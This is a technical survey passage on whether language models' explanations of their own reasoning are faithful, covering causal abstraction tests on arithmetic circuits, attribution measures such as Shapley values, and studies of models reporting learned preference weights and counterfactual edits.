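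More recent work extends the heuristics account but does not settle the dispute. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems written as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a core of neurons that all three formats share. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures.

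This gives some reason to expect that one description of how a model adds will hold however the user phrases the question. But Naganna and colleagues sorted the neurons with the scheme from the original heuristics work, so their study doesn't test that scheme independently. They also copied activations from the later layers, where a probe can already read the answer, so the transfer may have supplied the finished answer more than the method for reaching it.

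### What it means for an algorithm to describe a network

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a theory for comparing such accounts and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. A high-level algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network's internal states.

The column method has a variable for the carry, which is 1 for 36 + 59 and 0 for 32 + 41. To test whether a network uses this method, a researcher first proposes a mapping, which specifies a group of activations that represent the carry and which of their values stand for 0 and 1. She then replaces the carry in 36 + 59 with the carry from 32 + 41. In the algorithm, this changes the answer from 95 to 85. In the network, she runs 36 + 59 but replaces the chosen activations with those from 32 + 41. If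 the network also answers 85, the two interventions match.

If the model still answers 95 after the swap, those activations probably don't act as a carry. An answer of 75 would mean that the swap moved the tens digit from the other sum, 73, which is probably what happened in the MIB benchmark's search for a carry. A good choice of sums gives each possibility a different answer.

The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps in which the algorithm and the network agree. For a variable *V*, *n* pairs of a base problem *b* and a source problem *s*, and activations *H* that the mapping assigns to *V*, it is

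IIA(*V*) = (1/*n*) × the number of pairs for which Algorithm(*b*, with *V* from *s*) = Network(*b*, with *H* from *s*).

A score of 1 means that they always agreed. The swaps in *Modular Arithmetic* are interventions of this kind. Across its three main models, they produced the intended answer in 15% to 68.5% of additions. Digit-by-digit addition may therefore be only an approximate description of how these models add, or the researchers may have missed some of the relevant neurons.

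Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, also use a requirement called consistency, which involves no swaps. If *h* is a set of activations and τ is the mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables, then

τ(network step(*h*)) = algorithm step(τ(*h*)).

In other words, running the network and then translating its state gives the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm.

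### Why several algorithms can pass

Méloux and colleagues examined whether tests like these pick out a single explanation. They trained very small networks on logic problems so that they could list almost every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

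The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and then interpreted what the neurons in each part did. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for activations that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

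As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing only the simplest interpretations still left more than one. Networks trained on several logic problems at once had fewer interpretations, though the decline stopped at about four problems. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may also have fewer interpretations, but nobody can list all the candidates in a network that large to check.

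These counts overstate the difficulty for self-explanations. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they give the same algorithm but locate it in different neurons. A model's description of its method in words doesn't specify neurons, so that difference is irrelevant here. The perfect scores for both XOR algorithms are still a problem, because a model could describe either one and pass.

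Another problem is that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mappings to be linear. Most interpretability research assumes they are, so that a researcher can read a variable off the activations with a weighted sum. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if mappings can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Roughly, this is because the mapping can do the computation itself. For example, activations that preserve the numbers 36 and 59 contain enough information to calculate the carry, so a powerful enough mapping could calculate it even if the network never does.

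If every algorithm passes, the test can't show which one is correct, so researchers need to restrict the mappings they allow. But Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to trade off a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. In practice, researchers can check whether a method also gives a positive result on meaningless data. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix again after shuffling the order of the numbers, and the shuffled version had no causal effect. This makes it less likely that the original helix worked only because it was flexible enough to fit anything.

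One response is to stop asking for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Perhaps an explanation only needs to let people predict and control a system. That standard seems reasonable for someone who mainly wants to know when a model will make mistakes, but it seems less suited to "I carried the 1", which is a claim about a particular event.

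Non-uniqueness also weakens claims that a description is the right one more than claims that it is wrong. Even if several algorithms pass a test with simple mappings, many others can fail it. A thorough search that finds no working simple mapping for a carry is evidence against the column method, regardless of which other algorithms might describe the network. The evidence is weaker if the search covered only a few layers or one kind of mapping.

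### Rules that behaviour can check

Some descriptions are easier to test because they claim less. If a model reports that it labels a text "True" whenever the text contains the word "lizard", anyone can check this by giving the model more texts, without knowing how the network detects the word.

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built the ArticulateRules dataset around such cases for *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* They did most of the work by June 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The dataset has 29 types of rule, such as "starts with the word *W*" and "contains a digit". In the main test, a model was given 64 short strings of words labelled "True" or "False" and had to label another. In separate prompts, it had to choose the rule from two options or state it in its own words.

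A model could label ordinary strings correctly while using a rule that is close to the intended one but not the same. The researchers therefore altered some strings to expose this. They changed "paris" to "parisian", misspelled "receive" and replaced "cat" with the Spanish "gato". They also changed capitalization, because a model that has seen only "dog" could be using a rule that either includes or excludes "DOG". They left the type of alteration being tested out of the labelled examples.

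The table gives average accuracy in percent on the three types of rule that each model applied best to ordinary strings.

| Model | Ordinary strings | Altered strings | Choosing between two rules | Stating the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 96 | 82 | 51 | 0 |
| Babbage | 92 | 73 | 51 | 0 |
| Curie | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |

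Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3. The largest GPT-3 labelled about 90% of the altered strings correctly but stated the rule only 7% of the time. It also did no better than chance at picking the rule from two options, so its difficulty wasn't only in wording the rule. For GPT-4, the newest model tested, the gap between labelling correctly and stating the rule was only about 21 percentage points. The gap shrank so much between two generations of models that the GPT-3 results are a poor guide to what models can do in 2026.

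Sherburn and colleagues also trained the largest GPT-3 to apply the rules more reliably. Its accuracy then exceeded 90% on ordinary and altered strings for ten types of rule, but none of its 200 attempted explanations gave the correct rule. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, it still scored zero on seven of the ten. Training it to output only "True" or "False" may have made it worse at writing explanations in general, which would explain part of this failure.

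The alterations did not rule out every substitute for the intended rule. The researchers left one kind of alteration out of the training, then tested the model on it. The model exceeded 90% on all ten types of rule when they held out inserted instructions, but on only three when they held out Markdown formatting. For the other seven, it had learned a rule slightly different from the intended one. A perfectly accurate self-explanation would have had to mention how formatting affected the model's answers.

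Success is also ambiguous, because GPT-4 may have worked out the rule from the labelled examples, which were in the prompt when it stated the rule, without drawing on whatever produced its labels. A person could work out all the rules from 16 examples. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call good performance necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation.

### What a checkable description specifies

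A model's description of its algorithm can be checked only once its level of detail is specified. "I labelled it True because it contains 'lizard'" describes a relation between inputs and outputs, so observing the model's behaviour can confirm or refute it. For addition, a description at that level would amount to "I gave the sum", which is too weak. "I added the ones and carried" describes intermediate steps, so testing it requires looking inside the network. Differences in how individual neurons implement those steps shouldn't count against the description.

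The description should also name its intermediate quantities and what they depend on. In the column method, the carry is 0 or 1, depends only on the ones digits and changes the tens digit. Researchers then know what to look for and which swaps to try. The description doesn't need to include where the carry is in the model, but the researchers should decide in advance what kind of mapping they will accept.

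An algorithm description can also be tested by whether it predicts the model's errors, but existing accounts of arithmetic make little use of this test. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the two-digit sums right, which leaves about 1,950 wrong answers to study. Kantamneni and Tegmark limited their patching experiments to sums that the model could do. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones. Problems that the model got wrong had, on average, more matching heuristic neurons, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. This helps to explain errors after they occur, but a user couldn't use it to predict which sums the model would get wrong.

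A checkable description of how a model adds 36 + 59 might be: "I got the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Separately, I estimated the total at about 92, and I chose the nearest number ending in 5. If I had estimated 88, I would have answered 85." Researchers could lower the estimate inside the network to about 88, leave the last digit unchanged and see whether the answer changes to 85.

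## What it means for an input to have driven an answer

Anyone who can edit the prompt can test a claim such as "the debts drove my decision". But "drove" has several reasonable meanings, and the claim can be true under one and false under another.

Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B, and the prompt contains two clues that point to B: a hint from the user ("I think it's B") and an answer sheet. The model answers B if the prompt contains at least one of these clues and A otherwise. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability that the model answers B when the prompt contains only the clues in the set *S*. Then *v*(none) is 0, while *v*(hint), *v*(sheet) and *v*(hint, sheet) are all 1.

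### Four meanings of "drove"

An input is necessary if removing it changes the answer. Its removal effect is the probability of the answer with every input present, minus the probability of the same answer without that input. For the hint this is 1 − 1 = 0, because the answer sheet is still there. The sheet's removal effect is also 0, because the hint is still there. But removing both changes the answer from B to A.

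An input is sufficient if it yields the answer on its own. Each clue passes this test.

An input can also have a weight in a scoring rule. Let *x* be 1 if a clue is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose the model answers B whenever this score is above zero:

score = *b* + *w*(hint) × *x*(hint) + *w*(sheet) × *x*(sheet)

With *b* = −1 and both weights equal to 2, the score is −1 with no clue, 1 with one clue and 3 with both, which reproduces the model's answers. But a weight of 5 for the sheet would reproduce them too, so the answers alone don't determine the weights. Researchers usually estimate weights from a model's choices over many cases, so a weight describes a general policy more than it describes one answer.

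The Shapley value comes from work by Lloyd Shapley in 1953 on how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Add the inputs one at a time in a random order, note how much each one raises the probability of the answer when it arrives, and average over all orders. If the hint arrives first, it raises the probability of B from 0 to 1. If it arrives after the sheet, it adds nothing. Its average contribution is ½. For an input *i* among *d* inputs, the formula is

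φ(*i*) = the sum, over all sets *S* without *i*, of [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The factor in the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. *MaxShapley* (2025), which uses this method to credit the sources behind AI search answers, notes that the method is the only one that satisfies four standard conditions. Two of them are enough to determine the shares in this example: the shares must add up to the total change, and interchangeable inputs must get equal shares.

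| Meaning | Formula for the hint | Value | A claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | *v*(hint, sheet) − *v*(sheet) | 0 | "The hint did not change my answer" |
| Sufficiency | *v*(hint) | 1 | "The hint was enough for B" |
| Weight | *w*(hint) in the score | 2, in one of many rules that fit | "I weighed the hint and the sheet equally" |
| Shapley share | ½ [*v*(hint) − *v*(none)] + ½ [*v*(hint, sheet) − *v*(sheet)] | ½ | "I relied on the hint" |

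A model's statements "the hint did not change my answer" and "I relied on the hint" could both be defensible. They conflict only if "relied on" means that the model would have answered differently without the hint. Cases where a model uses a hint but would have given the same answer without it are probably common, because the model may already know the right answer.

Researchers disagree about which measure is at fault in this conflict. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers teams of language models in which every member has a duplicate. Removing any one member then has no effect, which the paper treats as a failure to credit that member's contribution. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) criticizes the Shapley value for crediting both of two models with identical outputs, although either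 could be removed. A measure that credits both duplicates suits someone dividing a reward, while one that reveals redundancy suits someone deciding what to delete.

Necessity can also be measured over a range of cases. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the probability that a factor is present, given the answer, and sufficiency as the probability of the answer, given that the factor is present. If all four combinations of clues are equally likely, the hint is present in two of the three that lead to B, so its necessity is 2/3, although its removal effect in the original prompt is 0. The factor "at least one clue" scores 1 on both measures, and a model that gave it as the reason would be more informative than one that split the credit equally between the two clues.

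### When inputs interact

Quite different rules would give the same Shapley share of ½. Under the third rule in the table, each clue raises the probability of B by ½.

| Rule | *v*(none) | *v* with one clue | *v* with both | Removal effect of each | Shapley share of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either clue is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| B needs both clues | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
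| Each clue adds a half | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

With two inputs, the Shapley share is the average of what an input adds alone and what it adds after the other input, so opposite kinds of interaction can cancel out. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) describes this share as an input's unique contribution plus half of the redundancy and half of the synergy between the two inputs. A weighted sum can distinguish these interactions only with an extra term for the two clues together. That term is −1 if either clue is enough, +1 if B needs both and 0 if the effects simply add up. A self-explanation that gives one number per input leaves out this term.

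Testing inputs in groups helps. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score the sentences that a model cites in support of a statement by how they affect the probability of that statement:

- Necessity: log p(statement | full text) − log p(statement | full text without the cited sentences)
- Sufficiency: log p(statement | cited sentences alone) − log p(statement | full text)

When they add these up, the term for the full text cancels. Suppose the model in the example gives B a probability of 0.99 with either or both clues and 0.01 with none. Citing only the hint scores log 0.99 − log 0.99 = 0, while citing both clues scores log 0.99 − log 0.01, or about 4.6. The pair therefore scores higher, though removing one clue at a time would miss its effect.

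Choosing the best of ten candidate citations in this way raised a model's average citation score from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. However, GPT-4o graded the citations on whether they supported the statements, so the improvement doesn't show that the cited sentences caused the model to write those statements.

The number of possible groups also doubles with each added input. Two inputs have four possible groups and twenty have more than a million, so software for estimating Shapley values usually evaluates only a sample.

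### Why one answer is not enough

Language models usually choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model choosing between A and B answers B 70% of the time with a hint and 40% of the time without it. Someone who runs each prompt once will see the same answer both times in 46% of such tests and conclude that the hint did nothing. In another 12%, the model will answer A with the hint and B without it, so the hint will seem to make B less likely. Even two runs of the prompt with the hint would give different answers 42% of the time.

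The useful quantity is the difference in probability, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With 100 runs of each prompt, the standard error of this difference is about 0.07, so the effect would be clear. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take far more runs.

Making the model always choose its most probable answer removes the noise but can hide an effect. If the hint raises the probability of B from 0.55 to 0.95, the answer is B either way. Instead of sampling new answers, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) feeds the words of the original response back to the model and records the probability it gives to each. This works well for a short answer. If the model reasons in writing first, keeping that text fixed would hide any effect of the hint that passes through the reasoning.

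Randomness also affects the guarantees behind the Shapley value, which assume that the same input always gives the same output. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine which guarantees still hold when a language model's outputs vary. For example, the shares may not add up to the total if the software samples a new answer each time it needs the value for the same combination.

### Absent, compared with what?

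To compute *v*(*S*), we have to decide what to do with the inputs that aren't in *S*. Deleting "I think it's B" shows whether the model would have answered B without the hint. Replacing it with "I think it's A" shows whether the answer follows the user's opinion. A model that can find the correct answer, B, but tends to defer to users might still answer B after the deletion and switch to A after the replacement. Rewording the hint as "it might be B" would test how much the user's confidence matters.

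Watson and colleagues argue that an explanation always contrasts a fact with a foil, even if only implicitly. A loan applicant is more likely to wonder why her credit score is below 700 than why it has its exact value. The comparison should fit what the person wants to know. "The debts mattered" could mean that they mattered compared with no debts, with the average applicant's debts or with slightly lower debts, and the removal effect may differ for each comparison.

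Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common ways of filling in the absent inputs, where *f* is the model's output:

- Single reference: *v*(*S*) = *f*(actual values for *S*, fixed reference values for the rest)
- Marginal: *v*(*S*) = the average of *f*(actual values for *S*, values drawn from the population for the rest)
- Conditional: *v*(*S*) = the average of *f* over cases that have the actual values for *S*

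The marginal and conditional versions generally differ when inputs are correlated. The loan model with a flat cut-off, for example, declines everyone with debts above 1,200 and never uses the postcode. Suppose half of applicants live in a postcode where everyone exceeds that limit, and the other half in one where nobody does. Take an applicant from the high-debt postcode.

In the marginal version, knowing only her postcode leaves the probability of "Declined" at 0.5, so the postcode gets a Shapley share of 0 and the debts get 0.5. In the conditional version, her postcode alone raises the probability to 1, because everyone there is over the limit, so the postcode and the debts get 0.25 each. The statement "the postcode did not matter" accurately describes what the model used, but the conditional result would be treated as evidence against it.

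The marginal version avoids this problem but creates combinations that never occur, such as low debts in the high-debt postcode, and a model may behave oddly on them. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) has a related difficulty when it assigns Shapley shares to documents that a search system passes to a language model. Its calculation assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents found for the same query tend to overlap.

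With text, deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, therefore replace the word with "[REDACTED]". They measure its influence as

*I*(*w*) = p(original answer | *x*) − p(original answer | *x* with *w* redacted).

They applied this to two versions of Tulu 2, an older open model, asking them to judge the sentiment of short texts. With the larger version, redacting the most influential word changed the answer in 30% of 1,000 cases, while replacing it with a word chosen to favour a different answer changed it in 44%. With the smaller version, the figures were 34% and 33%. So the choice of comparison can matter a lot, but doesn't always.

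### Disagreement among attribution methods

Many external methods attribute an output to inputs. LIME alters the input at random and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. One of them, Integrated Gradients, adds up these responses along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, report that researchers have adapted LIME and SHAP to language models, though it remains unclear how best to choose a baseline or remove a feature.

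In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets of tables, text and images. For text, they used a network that sorted news articles by topic, and looked at the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were in the same position on both lists. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods that scored pixels was 0.001.

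Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements in their own work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either resolved the disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them. The text model was an LSTM, a type of network that predates today's chatbots, so the exact figures may not carry over. But Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement with more features and, in some comparisons, with more complex models, so there is little reason to expect less disagreement with large language models.

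The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose the probability of B starts at 0.05, rises by 0.6 if the prompt contains the hint, the sheet or both, and rises by another 0.3 if it contains a relevant fact. With all three present, removing either clue changes nothing and removing the fact lowers the probability by 0.3, so the fact ranks first. Adding either clue alone raises the probability by 0.6 and adding the fact alone raises it by 0.3, so the fact ranks last. The Shapley shares are 0.3 for all three. Each calculation is correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that it is usually a mistake to look for the one correct explanation among several. That seems right for this example, but methods can also disagree because one of them is a poor approximation.

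*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This may make the explanations more convenient to use, but methods that agree can still make the same mistake.

### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people can use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. Its results apply to complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the shares assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline cases. Linearity means, roughly, that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

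If a model has only one input, completeness requires the input's share to equal *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f* over the baseline. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant who earns 3,000 a 0.5 probability of approval, and the average over other applicants is also 0.5. The share for income is then 0 whether the probability near 3,000 rises with income, falls or stays flat, so she can't learn from the share whether earning more would help.

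The general theorem concerns any test that uses only the attribution to distinguish between two kinds of behaviour near the actual input. If sensitivity is the test's worst-case chance of detecting one kind, and specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising the other, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin without looking at the model could do equally well. The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with almost any behaviour elsewhere, as reasonably complex neural networks can. It is a worst-case result, so methods could do better on trained networks. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler gradient methods and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

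The theorem covers continuous inputs, and the researchers say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. It doesn't directly apply to a hint that is either present or absent. If that hint is the only input and the baseline is its absence, its share equals the effect of removing it. But a similar problem returns with two hints, because a share of ½ is compatible with a removal effect of 0, ½ or 1.

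*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that use the inputs differently, so the result probably matters less for a self-explanation, which concerns one particular model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten continuous features takes about 20,000 queries. Testing the effect of a hint requires only two versions of the prompt, each run often enough to estimate the probabilities.

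### Checking self-reports against an external method

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) computes SHAP values for language models that classify financial records and also has the models predict whether each feature will have a positive, negative or neutral impact. A mismatch between a model's self-report and SHAP is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the model misreported what it used, because SHAP may be a poor estimate or the two may concern different quantities.

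*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* avoids much of this ambiguity because it tests the same change that each explanation describes. Its explainer models predict whether, and how, an answer would change if a specified hint were deleted, and the researchers check the prediction by deleting the hint.

The match is looser in the test by Doi and colleagues, who ask a model for the most important word and count its reply as faithful if redacting that word changes the answer. Redacting even the most influential word changed the answer in only about a third of cases, so a model that always named that word would fail about two-thirds of the time. The test is still useful for comparing models, but a score of 34% doesn't mean that 66% of the reports were false.

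Comparing a model's own explanations with each other requires similar care. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* found that ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 often rated some features as important but changed others when proposing an edit that would reverse the decision. Claude-4.6 was more consistent. Some mismatch is legitimate, since a small edit to a minor factor can tip a close decision, but low agreement throughout a dataset is harder to explain this way.

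### How the inputs were combined

Even a perfect attribution leaves out how the model combined its inputs. Changing either number in 36 + 59 changes the sum, so both drove the answer, 95. This would be true whether the network carried a 1, looked up the sum in a table, or combined an estimate of the sum with its last digit.

The same gap exists in the example with two clues. One network might read the hint first and check the answer sheet only if there is no hint, while another might always read both. Both give the same answer for every combination of clues, so their removal effects, sufficiency scores and Shapley shares are identical. If a model reports "I went with the hint and never used the sheet", adding and removing clues can't show whether this is true. A researcher would have to look inside the network for information from the sheet and test whether the network used it while the hint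 was present.

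## How accurately models report what drove their decisions

Researchers can judge whether a model's stated reasons are accurate only if they know the real ones, and for most decisions they don't. To get around this problem, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) trained two OpenAI models to act on arbitrary preferences, confirmed that they did so, and then asked them how much each consideration had influenced their decisions.

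### Preferences with known weights

The models were GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The researchers made up 100 customers with names such as Macbeth, Thor and Jason Bourne, and gave each of them one kind of thing to choose. Macbeth always chose between two flats, which differed on five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each customer, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. A negative weight means that less is better, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. With each attribute on a common scale, he takes the option with the higher score:

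score = *w*₁ × attribute 1 + *w*₂ × attribute 2 + … + *w*₅ × attribute 5

The researchers then fine-tuned both models, training them a little further on 50 choices by each customer. Each of the 5,000 examples contained the options and the choice, but not the weights.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each customer and fitted a logistic regression to the results. This method finds the weights that best predict the choices from

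log-odds of choosing A = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₅*d*₅,

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between A and B on attribute *i*, divided by that attribute's range. The recovered weights correlated with the original ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly, and an accurate report should describe the weights they really used. The researchers therefore compared the reports with the recovered weights.

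They showed the model another pair of options and told it to report only how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They averaged ten such reports for each customer. The reported weights correlated with the recovered ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

The model made each choice and each report in a separate context, the text it works from. If it had seen a record of Macbeth's choices, it could have noticed that he kept taking the flat with the lower ceiling and worked out the weight as any reader could. For the same reason, the model never wrote down a decision when it gave a report. The weights were random so that the model couldn't report them accurately by guessing what most people want. To check how well such guesses would work, the researchers asked the original models the same questions, without the fine-tuning, and those models' answers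 barely matched the weights.

| Correlation between reported weights and those behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model guessing the instilled weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model with instilled preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody instilled, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody instilled, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

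A model can reach a correlation of 0.54 without any information about how large the weights are. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a model that always reports +50 or −50 will reach 0.87 if it gets every sign right, and 0.54 if it gets the sign right for about four attributes in five. The models may well have had information about size too, but the correlation alone doesn't show that they did.

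For the third row of the table, the researchers fine-tuned the models again, on examples of accurate reports. They trained on 50 customers and tested on the other 50, then swapped the halves. They used the original random weights as the correct answers in training. The recovered weights probably still reflected some common-sense preferences, such as for larger flats, and the researchers did not want the models to improve just by learning to report those.

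The last two rows are closer to ordinary use because they concern preferences the models already had. The researchers introduced 100 new characters with new kinds of choice, such as Jean Valjean picking a breakfast cereal, and recovered the weights from 100 choices per character. Training on reports about the original customers made the models' reports about the new characters considerably more accurate.

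That result is encouraging but harder to interpret. Unlike random weights, the weights GPT-4o uses to choose cereal for Jean Valjean may be fairly easy to guess from common sense, so another model might have guessed them without knowing anything about GPT-4o. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale, for example that large negative numbers are acceptable.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, because the training on choices might also have made them inclined to report the weights. Perhaps GPT-4o learned something like a fact about Macbeth, that he dislikes high ceilings, and used it both to choose for him and to describe him. The report would still be accurate. Finding out whether it draws on the process behind the choice requires evidence from inside the network.

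### Naming a change that would reverse the answer

Models do much worse when they have to specify exactly what would have changed a decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on three simplified prediction tasks. In one, the model had to predict from age and education alone whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 2018. There are only 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers could collect the model's prediction for every one and find the smallest change that would have reversed each prediction. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

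After each prediction, the model had to edit the person's details so that it would predict the opposite. The researchers showed the edited details to the model in a new context and called the edit valid if the prediction reversed. They also measured how much larger each valid edit was than the smallest edit that would have worked, and divided that difference by the greatest distance between any two cases.

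When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, 97% of the edits on the income task were valid, on average, but the edits were often much larger than necessary. All of o3's edits were valid, and they overshot by 16% of that distance on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of edits were the smallest possible.

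The researchers then asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction. Most edits were now too small to do so, and validity on the income task fell to 36%. The share of edits that were exactly right rose to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any task.

When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. This suggests that most of its failures were not caused by unstable predictions, which would have left no fixed boundary to find. Some models may have failed because they could not compare the sizes of two edits, but o3 picked the closest of four alternatives every time in a separate test.

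The model doesn't seem to try to predict its own answers. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote about house prices. The texts often discussed the boundary of some external model and never addressed whether an edit would change DeepSeek-R1's own prediction. When the researchers prompted it to predict its own answers as it went along, validity rose only from 21% to 23%.

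The standard here is high because the researchers did not measure how far the invalid edits fell short. A model that puts the boundary one year of age too low scores no better than one that is far off. A near miss may still help a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, though she would be rejected again if she only reached the stated figure.

A study from September 2026, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reports much better results for text. It covers ten open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, or whether one sentence followed from another, and then tried to reverse their own answers by making minimal edits to the text. Averaged over three kinds of prompt, the smallest Llama succeeded 4% of the time on film reviews and 20% on sentence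 pairs, while the largest succeeded 89% of the time on both. Qwen models improved similarly, and each doubling in size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

But these edits may not require much self-knowledge. In the study's example, the model replaces "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" with "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". That would change almost any reader's verdict, so it would change the model's too, whatever the model relies on. Larger models may do better because they are better at writing and recognising positive reviews. In the basic prompt, the model is asked for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicts, and isn't told that it made the original judgement. Giving each model's edits to the other models would test this. If the edits reversed the other models' answers just as often, the success rates would reflect knowledge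 of film reviews more than self-knowledge.

The study also measures how close each edited review is to the original, since nobody can search all possible reviews for the smallest edit that works. Its models therefore never had to find the exact point where the answer changes, which is the task o3 failed.

### Scoring the parts of a record

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (June 2026) uses two newer models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and ChatGPT-5, and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B. The models judged whether pairs of records from ten datasets matched. In the same reply, they scored how much each feature contributed to the answer and proposed an edit that would reverse it. A feature could be a whole field, such as a camera's model name, or a single word.

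To check the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring features, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and measured how well the model still matched records. If the scores are accurate, performance should drop sharply once the first few features are gone, so a smaller area under the performance curve is better. For whole fields, the models' own scores gave areas between 0.15 and 0.32, while external attribution methods, such as an adaptation of LIME for matching records, stayed below 0.1. The models' edits to fields reversed the answer 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for edits from external methods.

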